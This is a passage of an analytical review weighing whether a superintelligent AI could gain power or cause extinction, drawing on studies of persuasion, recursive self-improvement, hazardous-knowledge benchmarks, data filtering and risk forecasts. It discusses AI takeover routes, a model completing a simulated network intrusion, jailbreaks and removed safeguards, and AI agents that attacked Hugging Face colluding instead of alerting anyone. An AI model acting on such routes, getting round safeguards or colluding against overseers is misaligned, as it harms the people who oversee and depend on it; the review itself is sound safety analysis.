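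The journalist Timothy Lee used the point about complexity against Yudkowsky and Soares in *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, published in Understanding AI in 2025. Lee accepts that AI may surpass people and that nobody knows how to give it the right goals, but he doubts that it would become powerful enough to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares guess in their book that a superintelligence would need less than a week to "crack the secrets of DNA" and could then design living things to order. They also argue there that AI developers can't foresee what their training will produce, just as nobody, however clever, could have foreseen the peacock's tail from the principles of evolution. Lee likes that argument but thinks it applies to superintelligence too. If some systems are too complex for any mind to predict, a superintelligent biologist would still have to do experiments, and many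 would fail.

Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that a problem too complex for a human mind may not be too complex for a better one. They could also say that winning a conflict doesn't require perfect prediction. If neither of two generals can foresee how a battle will go, the one who guesses better still has an advantage. Complexity would make an AI slower and less certain of success, but wouldn't reduce its abilities to those of people.

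A formula that computer scientists call Amdahl's law gives an idea of how much slower. If thinking takes up a share *p* of a project and becomes *s* times faster, while everything else takes as long as before, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Suppose a weapon would take human scientists ten years to develop, eight of thinking and two of experiments. An AI that thinks 100 times as fast gets through the thinking in about a month, but the experiments still take two years. The project goes about 4.8 times as fast (1 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8/100)), and even infinitely fast thinking would make it only five times as fast.

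MIRI replies that a better thinker also finds ways to need fewer experiments, as the designers of space probes do. By the same formula, halving the experiments as well would make the project 9.3 times as fast. Cutting them to a tenth would make it about 36 times as fast, and the weapon would take less than four months. Once thinking is very fast, any further speedup depends almost entirely on how many experiments it can replace.

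Amodei thinks greater intelligence could replace many experiments in the long run. Researchers might learn from cells in a dish what they now learn from live animals, or build instruments that supply the missing data. He notes that biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. They seem to have been held up more by the lack of an idea than by the lack of an experiment. Amodei believes that such discoveries could come at least ten times as fast if there were many more talented researchers. At ten times the speed, the 25 years would have been two and a half. Progress at that rate would transform medicine, but it is much slower than mastering DNA in a week.

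AlphaFold supports both sides. It can predict in minutes a protein structure that might have taken a laboratory months to measure, but it learned from structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring. Nobody has comparable data on how to make a pathogen that kills everyone.

Software should be a favourable case for a fast thinker, because programmers can test their work almost at once. Yet the economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found in 2026 that AI tools raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, without a corresponding rise in downloads. If we treat the 180% as coding 2.8 times as fast, Amdahl's law gives a 30% gain when coding makes up about 36% of the work. Programmers presumably spent much of the rest deciding what to build, checking it and agreeing on changes. The study supports the critics, but most released software gives nobody any power. The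 study also measured people using AI within existing ways of working, so it can't show what would happen if an AI did the whole job.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report a laboratory trial in Massachusetts that tested how much AI advice helps people with hands-on work. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. Both groups could use the internet, and one could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on tasks that represented the main steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers told them what to achieve but not how, and the list of available materials included some that the tasks did not require.

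Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). AI users succeeded more often at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also got further in the procedures, leading at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

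The trial supports the view that knowledge doesn't easily turn into practical ability. AI models had outperformed experts on written biology tests, but they often gave these novices the wrong genetic sequences and reagents, and the novices couldn't always tell. But the evidence is weak because so few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the actual rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. The models were also more than a year old by the end of 2026.

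The trial can't show what an AI could achieve with more skilled people doing the laboratory work. The participants decided what to ask, and two in five of those with access to AI never uploaded a photograph for it to examine. A superintelligence that wanted laboratory work done would try to hire experienced technicians.

### Power needs resources and cooperation

An AI needs money to hire technicians, and people willing to work for it. Lee argues that chess, a favourite example of people who fear superintelligence, hides this difficulty. Both players start with the same pieces, see the whole board and know all the rules, so a small difference in skill can decide the game. An AI that wanted to take over the world would start with far fewer resources than the governments and companies it had to defeat.

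Lee's historical example is the Second World War. Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard helped the United States build the atomic bomb, and Alan Turing helped Britain read German messages. None of them gained much political power, and Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill stayed in charge despite being far worse at mathematics. Putting the scientists' ideas to use required uranium plants and listening stations that only governments could provide.

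The example shows that intelligence doesn't automatically bring power, but it is weaker evidence about an intelligent opponent that is trying to get power. Fermi and Turing wanted the Allies to win and weren't plotting against Roosevelt or Churchill. They also weren't better at politics than those leaders, whereas a superintelligence, as usually defined, would be.

In an October 2026 analysis of how failures involving AI might spread into a global catastrophe, Sienicki and Sienicki explain why intelligence alone is not enough for decisive power. A system's power also depends on how much it acts on its own, what resources it can use, which decisions people let it make, and how it works with people and other systems. A model that can only recommend a bank transfer has less power than the same model with permission to make the transfer. They write these factors as a formula but leave open how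 they combine, so nobody can calculate anything from it. They also stress that an AI doesn't need all these advantages to be dangerous, since a system of modest ability could do great harm if someone put it in charge of something important.

An AI system may gain a strong position without having to win it through intelligence, because people routinely give AI systems resources and authority. For example, once a power company relies on an AI to balance its grid, the managers may still be able to switch it off but be afraid to, since nobody else can do the work. Sienicki and Sienicki note that a company can avoid this by keeping trained staff and a tested backup.

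An AI might also take access that nobody gave it. Britain's AI Security Institute tests this with a simulated attack on a company network. The attack has 32 steps, which the institute estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, in three of ten attempts. The model completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model. This is evidence for the intelligence view, because the model gained control of a network by combining many small steps, much as Yudkowsky had imagined. But nobody was defending the simulated network, and the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms, so the test can't show that an AI could take over a well-guarded network or keep control once the owners noticed.

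### Whether AI can talk people into helping

An AI that can't seize what it needs could try to persuade people to provide it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares AI with human persuaders in four experiments covering 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI for about 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. The researchers didn't tell them which they were talking to.

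The human side included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation each and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI still shifted opinions six points more than they did. Many of the debaters then spent two four-hour sessions studying the AI, and could see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. The gap narrowed to about four points. The researchers found no convincing evidence that any of the 275 individual persuaders in the first two experiments was better than the AI.

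The AI's advantage seems to have come from speed. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to the length and speed of human replies, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation was a better predictor of how far people changed their minds than the number of accurate claims. Participants mostly couldn't tell which claims were false.

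This result doesn't clearly support either view. AI won by saying more, not by understanding people more deeply, so the study is weak evidence that superior insight lets a mind control others. But speed is a real advantage, since no person could be trained to write 294 words in under a second. AI can also hold many conversations at once, which the experiments didn't measure.

The effects faded within months. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, typically ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a conversation about something else, AI raised about 21p more per person and professional fundraisers about 7p more. Neither effect was detectable four and a half months later.

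Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to such donation experiments, that people often give to charity anyway, applies here too. The participants were also paid volunteers who had little to lose by changing their minds. Improving a stranger's opinion of a policy is very different from persuading an army officer to disobey orders. But an AI seeking power might need to persuade only a few people in the right jobs, and it could talk to them every day for months. No one has tested whether repeated conversations make the effect last.

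People could also use AI to defend themselves. Lee points out that anyone facing a chess program can run a copy of it and play the moves it recommends, which would win about half the time. A hostile AI would therefore face people helped by the second-best AI, which Lee expects to be only a few months behind.

His defence works only if the advisers side with humans. AI systems trained in similar ways may share the same faults, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face cooperated with one another instead of alerting anyone. People would also need to act on advice they might not understand. If the best AI pulled far ahead, even honest advice from the others might not be good enough, so the defence also depends on how quickly AI can improve itself.

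### Whether AI research feeds itself

In *When Machines Improve Machines*, an excerpt from one of his books, Vinding quotes the software engineer Ramez Naam, who pointed out that Intel used powerful computers to design faster chips, which then went into more powerful computers. Intel grew enormously, but its growth slowed as it got larger, because other things held it back. Vinding expects AI's growth to be limited in the same way. Even if a million times as many agents were writing software, they would soon be waiting for hardware and energy.

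The best attempt to measure AI's own loop comes from Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They ask when AI progress would keep accelerating even if companies hired no more researchers and bought no more computers. In simplified form, their condition is

*r* × *e* × *c* > 1

Here *r* is the return to research, or how much faster algorithms improve when research effort grows faster. Cunningham and colleagues put it at about 1, because research effort and the efficiency of algorithms have both roughly tripled every year in recent years. The term *c* is the effect of better algorithms on AI's abilities. They put it at 6.5, which means an AI gains about seven points on the Epoch Capabilities Index when its algorithms become three times as efficient. The remaining term, *e*, is how much one more point on the index raises research productivity,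 and it is the hardest to measure.

With those figures, the product passes 1 when each point adds about 15% to research productivity. Cunningham and colleagues estimate from engineers' reports about their own work that each point has added about 9% since coding agents appeared, which makes the product 1 × 0.09 × 6.5, or about 0.6. That is well below 1, the point at which the loop, like Yudkowsky's reactor, changes its behaviour.

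The estimate counts against an explosion already being under way, but it depends on uncertain figures. One study that Cunningham and colleagues cite found that algorithms had become ten times as efficient each year, rather than three times. If that is right and the other figures stay the same, *r* is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, below the estimated 9%. Engineers' reports of their own productivity aren't very reliable either. Cunningham and colleagues call their calculation very rough and think AI's effect on research has been growing, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

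If AI systems sped up AI research, the acceleration might not last. Researchers need computers to test their ideas, and by one estimate, about 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and other work besides final training runs. If AI systems proposed ideas faster than the computers could test them, further gains in the systems' ability would speed up research less. Some improvements also have a ceiling. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed.

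Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish the narrow abilities that help improve algorithms from the broad abilities that matter in the rest of the economy. AI may improve fastest at tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as making a program run faster. A system could therefore become extremely good at AI research without becoming much better at running a laboratory or winning an election. In that case, even a self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress might not produce an AI that could overpower anyone.

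According to *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), AI research could cross the threshold at which it amplifies itself before any acceleration is visible. The crossing depends on how strongly each generation of AI helps to build the next, not on how capable the AI already is. Rapid progress can also have other causes, such as spending on computers. Tracking how fast AI improves is therefore not enough to detect the crossing, and Cunningham and colleagues want companies to publish more direct measures, such as the share of technical advances that AI produces.

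### What an AI would need to kill everyone

An AI could overpower governments without being able to kill everyone. In 2025, Michael Vermeer and his colleagues at RAND studied this difference by examining how an AI might cause extinction with nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens or geoengineering (deliberate changes to the climate, such as releasing gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide). They assumed that people are numerous, adaptable and spread across the planet, so an AI that killed most of them would still have to find the survivors. They couldn't describe a case in which an AI would definitely succeed, but they also couldn't rule out that one could.

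Their study found that an AI would need four things to cause human extinction. It would have to aim for extinction and be connected to important physical systems, such as weapons or factories. It would also have to be able to persuade or deceive people, so that they helped it and didn't notice what it was doing. Finally, it would have to keep running without human maintenance.

Only persuasion and deception are mainly a matter of thinking, and Hackenburg's experiments give limited evidence that AI is already good at persuasion. The AI would have to obtain the physical connections from people or steal them. Operating without people is the most demanding requirement, since the AI's computers need electricity, repairs and eventually new chips. Until robots can do all that work, an AI that killed everyone would soon stop working too. This dependence wouldn't protect people from an AI that didn't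 care about its own survival, but an AI that wanted to pursue a goal for centuries would have a strong reason to wait until robots could replace them.

MIRI expects people to die as a side effect of a superintelligence taking what they need to live, so it would dispute that an AI must aim at extinction to cause it. If MIRI is right, the AI would still need power over the physical world, but not a plan to hunt down survivors. The failure of RAND's experts to find a route certain to cause extinction is only weak evidence that none exists, because they were humans trying to imagine what a better mind would do. It is better evidence that there is no easy route.

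Sienicki and Sienicki similarly argue that even if an AI causes enormous harm, anyone predicting extinction still has to explain why the harm spreads, why nobody stops it and why no group of survivors adapts. An AI's great skill at mathematics or programming is evidence that it might start such a chain of events, but not that it could complete it. An AI that aimed only to take permanent control of the future would not need a pathogen, and it could leave human workers to maintain its power stations.

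## Whether dangerous abilities come with general ability

The second disagreement is over whether dangerous capabilities increase with general intelligence. A dangerous capability is a specific ability, such as designing pathogens or attacking computer networks, that could cause mass harm. RAND's researchers listed things an AI would need in order to kill everyone, and one was skill at deceiving people. If such capabilities always rise with general intelligence, people can anticipate them by tracking how intelligent AI systems become. But if a system can gain or lose them separately, people have to monitor each one, even in systems that nobody would call intelligent.

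More than a century ago, psychologists found that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. They call whatever the tests have in common a general factor, and AI researchers now look for one in the scores of AI models.

### How to extract a general factor

Researchers start with a table that has one row for each model and one column for each test. Since the tests use different scales, they restate every score as a number of standard deviations above or below the average for that test. They then combine each model's restated scores, *z*, into a single number:

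general score = *w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + … + *w*ᵦ*z*ᵦ

Here *b* is the number of tests and the *w*'s are weights. The usual method, principal component analysis, fixes the overall size of the weights and finds the weights that spread the models' general scores as widely as possible. The resulting combination is the first principal component. Its share of the variance is the proportion of all the differences in the table that this one number can reproduce.

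The share depends on how closely the tests agree. If every pair of tests had the same correlation, *r*, it would be

(1 + (*b* − 1) × *r*) ÷ *b*

For twelve unrelated tests, that is only 8%. It rises to 54% if the correlation is 0.5 and to 82% if it is 0.8.

The differences between a model's actual test results and those its general score would predict matter a great deal here. If a model were mediocre at eleven tests but outstanding at virology, its general score would look unremarkable, and its skill at virology would show up only in these differences.

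### The newest figures

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed a public leaderboard from 6 July 2026. The main sample had 96 entries, some of which were the same model run at different levels of effort, with scores on twelve tests of academic knowledge, programming, professional work and other skills. The first component accounted for 79.4% of the variance. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for a single factor across 156 models and ten tests, and *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports 90% for 19 models and only five tests.

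*Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, found that the first component captures a smaller share of the variance, about half. Epoch's tests may agree less because they are more varied, covering video, games and computer use as well as mathematics and programming. Many models also lacked scores on some tests, so Epoch estimated these from the scores of similar models.

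Tests agree partly because newer models do better on almost all of them. Almost any test will rank a 2026 model above a 2019 one, so tests look more alike when the models span many years. Epoch AI gives this warning about its own correlations, which have a median of 0.79 between tests of the same kind and 0.68 between tests of different kinds. Using a stricter method that sets aside whatever is peculiar to a single test, Zhu found that the general factor accounted for 74.5% of what the tests had in common. After Zhu adjusted for release dates, this fell to 59.6%, although the sample was small enough that the drop could be due to chance. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) suggests that the first component also partly reflects model size.

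A model's general score still predicts much of its performance on specific tests. When Zhu hid the results of one professional-work test at a time, an average of the other tests explained about 77% of the differences between models on the hidden test. Using three factors instead of a single average explained 81%. But none of the twelve tests covered hacking or dangerous pathogens, so neither figure shows how well general ability predicts the abilities people fear most.

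### Whether hazardous knowledge follows

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) made the best-known attempt to test whether dangerous abilities come with general ability. In *Safetywashing*, they suspected that companies could present ordinary gains in ability as progress on safety. They gave 26 chat models a general ability score based on the first principal component of their results on twelve tests, which captured 70.8% of the variance. They then checked how closely results on various safety tests followed that score, including the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity knowledge that could help someone cause harm.

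Models with higher general scores also tended to score higher on tests of hazardous knowledge. The correlation was 0.875 for biology, 0.811 for chemistry and 0.860 for cybersecurity. For QuALITY, an ordinary reading test, it was 0.888, so hazardous biology scores followed general ability about as closely as reading scores did.

Even with a correlation of 0.875, a model can know more or less about hazardous biology than its general score predicts. If we treat the figure as an ordinary correlation, general scores account for about 77% of the variance in hazardous-biology knowledge, and a model's actual score typically differs from its predicted score by nearly half a standard deviation. A model predicted to get an average score could therefore easily do better than two-thirds of the others.

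Ren and colleagues also tested how well the models resisted jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. More capable models had more hazardous knowledge but were no better at resisting jailbreaks, and if anything were slightly worse.

The models in that study are far behind today's, but later evidence on biology mostly supports the same conclusion. SecureBio now publishes a Bio Capabilities Index, which combines biology tests using the same method as Epoch's general index. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* reports a clear rise across successive generations of models. This is limited evidence, because almost every AI ability has risen over the same years. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) compares models at a single time on questions about laboratory work with human pathogens, chosen because biosecurity experts worry that people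 might use those pathogens as weapons. All the models scored between 48.3% and 61%, above the human experts, and the five best were within one point of one another. If virology were a speciality that each company had to pursue on purpose, we might expect larger gaps.

Low scores are harder to interpret than high ones. In one round of tests, SecureBio found that Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused between 35% and 90% of the questions in some sets but did better than a newer model on the questions they answered. A researcher who counted refusals as wrong answers would conclude that the two models lacked knowledge they had. Tests also stop being useful once every good model passes them. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* that many biology tasks no longer distinguish between models and that recent gains are concentrated in the difficult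 ones.

Another problem is that these are mostly written tests. Epoch AI notes that expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on Virology Capabilities Test questions from their own specialities, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a score of 43.8% for a leading model. The same review warns that high scores may not predict success in a laboratory, and the trial with novices in Massachusetts is a good reason to take that warning seriously. General ability seems to bring knowledge of dangerous biology, but whether it also brings the practical skill is much less certain.

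### A jump in hacking ability

In cybersecurity, a dangerous ability may have improved faster than general ability. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that Epoch's general index includes almost no hacking tests, so anyone who watched only that index could have missed a sudden improvement in hacking. Epoch built a separate cyber index to look for one.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) used this index to examine Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model that completed the simulated attack on a company network. The version Anthropic gave to selected companies in April was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of three to thirteen months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was only two or three months ahead. An earlier version of Mythos Preview was close to GPT-5.5, so much of the lead appeared between two versions of the same model.

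The jump was in exploiting software flaws, that is, writing attacks that use them. Epoch was less sure that the model was much better at finding flaws. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked piece of software, got one minor flaw and four false alarms from the model. The start-up AISLE claims that some small, freely available models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. If so, part of a dangerous ability was already available in systems with much less general ability.

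People disagree about whether the model's general ability jumped as well. According to thezvi's *Claude Mythos #3*, Ramez Naam placed the model on Epoch's general scale and found that it broke the trend for Anthropic's own models but not the trend for all companies together. thezvi prefers the comparison with Anthropic's earlier models and so believes there was a real break. On Naam's reading, hacking ability pulled ahead of general ability, whereas on thezvi's the two may have jumped together.

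Either way, a seven-month error is small in a forecast of the decade but large for a hospital that needs time to repair its software.

### Why the scores move together

A correlation doesn't show that two abilities have to go together. Tall people tend to weigh more, but a tall person can lose weight without getting shorter. In its article on "Claudiness", Epoch AI offers two explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, and developers can only raise that one ability. In a "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, and models improve at all of them because customers want them all and developers fund the work.

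The article takes its name from the second, much smaller component in Epoch's data. Models score high on it if they are good at working as agents but relatively poor at understanding video and at advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic had concentrated on agents that write software, and this didn't make its models exceptional at mathematics. Epoch rightly treats this as only slight evidence for the contingent world, since the component was barely distinguishable from noise.

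In a deep world, a company that made its AI better at programming would also make it better at virology, whether it wanted to or not. In a contingent world, the company could leave virology out, but another company could build an AI that was good at virology without being especially intelligent.

Today's models have some features of both. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, by Morris, Altman and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), calls them "jagged" because they match experts on many hard tasks and fail at others that most people find simple. The paper recommends that developers measure this unevenness directly. An average score hides it, since a model that planned holidays badly and cyberattacks superbly could have the same average as one that was decent at both. People who judged the first model by its holiday planning would underestimate its ability to plan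 a cyberattack.

### Dangerous abilities in narrow systems

Systems with no general intelligence provide some of the clearest evidence that dangerous abilities can exist without it. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022), by Fabio Urbina and colleagues, describes a demonstration using a small American company's software, which proposed new molecules for medicines and steered away from toxic ones. For a conference on chemical and biological weapons, the researchers had it look for toxicity instead. In under six hours it proposed about 40,000 molecules that met their criteria, including known nerve agents and new molecules that it predicted would be at least as poisonous.

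The software couldn't hold a conversation, plan anything or make a molecule. The researchers didn't make any either, so nobody knows how many of the predictions were right. Making and spreading a poison would still have been difficult. The demonstration is very weak evidence about extinction, but strong evidence about where dangerous abilities come from. The software could find poisons because a good drug-discovery program has to predict which molecules are harmful, and a company that removed that ability would ruin the product.

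Biology gives a more worrying case, because viruses, unlike poisons, copy themselves. In *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models* (2025), Samuel King and colleagues, mostly at Stanford University and the Arc Institute in California, used AI models called Evo to write complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect only bacteria. Evo models learn from DNA sequences much as a chatbot learns from text. The researchers tested roughly 300 designs in the laboratory, and 16 produced working viruses. Some of these could kill bacteria that had become resistant to the natural virus the designs were based on.

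These viruses can't infect people, and Evo's developers had left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of the training data. The natural virus was also a very easy template, because it has only 11 genes and has been studied for decades. Expert biologists chose it, sorted the designs and did all the laboratory work. Still, Evo can't answer a simple question in English, and it wrote working genomes that don't exist in nature. Epoch AI says highly specialised models may score low on its index even if they are very capable in their own field, so a government that tracked only general intelligence would have no reason to look at Evo.

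Someone who holds the intelligence view can reply that the biologists using Evo supplied the general intelligence, since they had to know what to ask for and how to test the results. A general AI agent might one day take over much of that work, running the specialised model itself and explaining the results to someone with less training. General ability would then make every specialised tool more dangerous. This is a good reason to watch general systems closely, but the tools still deserve attention because skilled people can already use them.

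### Removing knowledge from a general system

If dangerous knowledge were inseparable from general ability, removing it from a model would make the model worse at everything. Researchers have tried two ways to remove it without that loss.

The first is unlearning, in which developers train a finished model to lose particular knowledge. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes a method that lowered models' scores on WMDP while largely preserving their general abilities. However, the knowledge may only be suppressed, and further training can bring it back. Esvelt's retraining undid the safeguards on an open model for a few hundred dollars.

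The second approach is to keep the knowledge out from the start. Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues tried this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study by EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and Britain's AI Security Institute. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They trained some on all the text and others on text filtered to remove documents about dangerous biology. The models trained on the filtered text did little better than guessing on questions about the hazardous material, but matched the others on tests of unrelated abilities.

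The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the filtered models further on up to 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of text about biological threats. The filtered models still resisted relearning it far better than models whose developers had added safeguards after training.

The *Deep Ignorance* experiment is better evidence than any correlation that dangerous abilities can be separated from general ability, because the researchers changed only the training text and measured the effects. In the models Ren and colleagues studied, hazardous biology and general ability rose together, but the developers had probably trained those models on whatever text they could get. *Deep Ignorance* shows that the link can depend on which text developers use.

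It has two important limits. A model with 6.9 billion parameters is small, and a much more capable one might work out some of the missing facts from the ordinary biology it still knew. The filtered models could also understand and use the hazardous information if somebody put it in the prompt.

### Three abilities instead of one threshold

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks (also a co-author of *Safetywashing*), Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang favour tracking particular abilities, namely cyberattack, virology and automated AI research, over waiting for AI to cross an AGI threshold. AI skilled at hacking or virology would make it easier for small groups to cause a catastrophe. AI that did AI research could start what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems improve AI systems with little human involvement.

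An advantage of their approach is that people can test for these abilities, even though they can't agree on what AGI is. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, uses the term for AI that can do nearly all non-physical work as well as an expert, even on complicated projects lasting months. OpenAI has declared an "AGI era", so a government that had promised to act when AGI arrived might now be arguing about whether AGI had arrived. It could more easily decide whether a model could break into a power company's network.

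A second reason is that AI models' abilities are uneven. A model could be an expert virologist, which is the ability a terrorist would want, years before it could run a business or manage a building site. Dangerous abilities also don't all reach dangerous levels at the same time. OpenAI puts GPT-6.2 Astra in a higher risk category for cybersecurity than for biology or self-improvement. These ratings don't measure the three abilities on a common scale, but they require different precautions at different times.

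Automated AI research is the weak point in the list because it is so close to general ability. AI researchers read papers, form theories, write software, design experiments, notice when a result looks wrong and decide what to try next. A system that did all of this well would be solving unfamiliar problems across many domains, which is what general intelligence means. Anyone who tracks automated AI research carefully is therefore tracking much of what matters on the intelligence view.

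The ability to develop AI can also produce the other two dangers. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) warns that a stolen or escaped model with this ability could improve itself or other systems in dangerous ways. If its makers had filtered virology out of its training data, it might train a new model without the filter, or build a specialised tool like Evo. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that AI that speeds up research in general will bring new weapons of mass destruction, which can't be included in a list written in 2025 because they haven't been invented yet.

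AI research may not require broad ability. Cunningham and colleagues suggested that a system could excel at improving algorithms without improving much at anything else. Such a system would still be dangerous because it could build better systems, and a test of general ability might not reveal it. That would be a reason to test for automated research directly, as Hendrycks and colleagues want.

General ability also makes it hard to keep knowledge out of a system permanently, because a generally intelligent system can learn. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* could use a text that somebody gave them, and an AI agent with internet access could search for one on its own. The protection filtering offers therefore depends on who is seeking the knowledge. A novice who doesn't know which papers matter gets little help from a model that has never read them. An expert who already has the papers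 can supply them, but also needs less help. A superintelligence with its own aims would know what it was missing and could find it, unless the information was secret or getting it required repeating experiments.

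## How risk estimates divide the danger between AI and other technologies

A virus designed with an AI's help is both a biological danger and an AI danger, but researchers who estimate the chance of extinction usually list the two separately. People who disagree about where the danger starts cite these estimates against each other.

The best-known list of risk estimates is in *The Precipice* (2020), by the philosopher Toby Ord. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at one in six, and attributed more than half of it to AI with the wrong goals. These were one person's judgements about many fields. The economist Ezra Karger told Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, that he wanted to know whether other people would give similar numbers. In 2022 he and his colleagues at the Forecasting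 Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its participants were experts on the various risks and "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions about events such as elections.

The table compares Ord's figures and the tournament's medians with newer estimates. Most of the older numbers come from a summary that Hadshar wrote with the institute. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports the result of a 2023 survey of AI researchers. A revised version of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives the forecast on Metaculus, a public prediction site, as of March 2026. The newest figures come from a panel of AI experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. A dash means that the table has no figure for that cause, though estimates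 may exist elsewhere.

| Date and group | Outcome and horizon | AI | Engineered pathogens | Nuclear weapons | All causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020, Ord | Existential catastrophe by 2120 | 10% | 3.3% | 0.1% | 16.7% |
| 2022, superforecasters | Fewer than 5,000 people left by 2100 | 0.38% | 0.01% | 0.074% | 1% |
| 2022, experts | Fewer than 5,000 people left by 2100 | 3% | – | 0.5% | 6% |
| 2022, superforecasters | More than 10% of people die within five years, by 2100 | 2.13% | 0.8% | 4% | 9% |
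| 2022, experts | More than 10% of people die within five years, by 2100 | 12% | – | – | 20% |
| 2023, AI researchers | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment, no date | 5% | – | – | – |
| March 2026, Metaculus | Extinction or near-extinction by 2100 | about 3% | – | – | 5% |
| May–June 2026, AI experts, if AI progress is rapid | More than 10% of people die within five years, by 2100 | 10% | – | – | 15% |
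| May–June 2026, AI experts, if AI progress is slow | More than 10% of people die within five years, by 2100 | 2% | – | – | – |

Ord's estimates cover every existential catastrophe, not only extinction, and they run 20 years longer than the tournament's. These differences explain part of the gap between his 16.7% and the superforecasters' 1%, though probably not most of it.

Which technology ranks as most dangerous also depends on the size of the disaster. Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but that AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. A reader could cite either result as the superforecasters' view of the greatest danger.

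The tournament's forecasters stopped updating their answers on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In a survey after the tournament, the institute asked them to assume that AGI would arrive by 2070. Superforecasters then raised their estimate of AI extinction risk from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. The original estimates were therefore low partly because forecasters doubted that AGI would arrive by then.

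The superforecasters' figures for AI, nuclear weapons, pathogens and natural disasters such as asteroids add up to 0.47%, less than half of their 1% total. The institute asked for the total separately, and medians don't have to add up. But anyone using these figures to calculate AI's share of the danger has to decide how to treat the remaining 0.53 percentage points.

In the 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute calculated AI's share for each expert and took the median, which was about 30% if AI remained a capable assistant to human workers and 67% if AI matched or surpassed the best people at mental and physical tasks by 2030. This fits the intelligence view, since the experts expected the danger to rise with AI's general ability. However, these figures are evidence only of what the experts believe, and they concern deaths on a huge scale rather than extinction.

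The survey of AI researchers has drawn the most criticism. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, declined to take part after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said that many of them were written from the perspective of people who already feared extinction. The answers also varied widely. The median was 5%, but a minority of very high answers raised the mean to 16.2%.

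### How the tournament worked

The 169 participants began by forecasting alone. They then joined teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters, and could revise their answers. In the third stage the institute mixed the two groups, and in the last each team saw the other teams' predictions. Participants explained their reasoning throughout, and the institute paid prizes for explanations that teammates found useful. A separate survey afterwards covered engineered pathogens, because the funders worried that discussing them might spread dangerous ideas.

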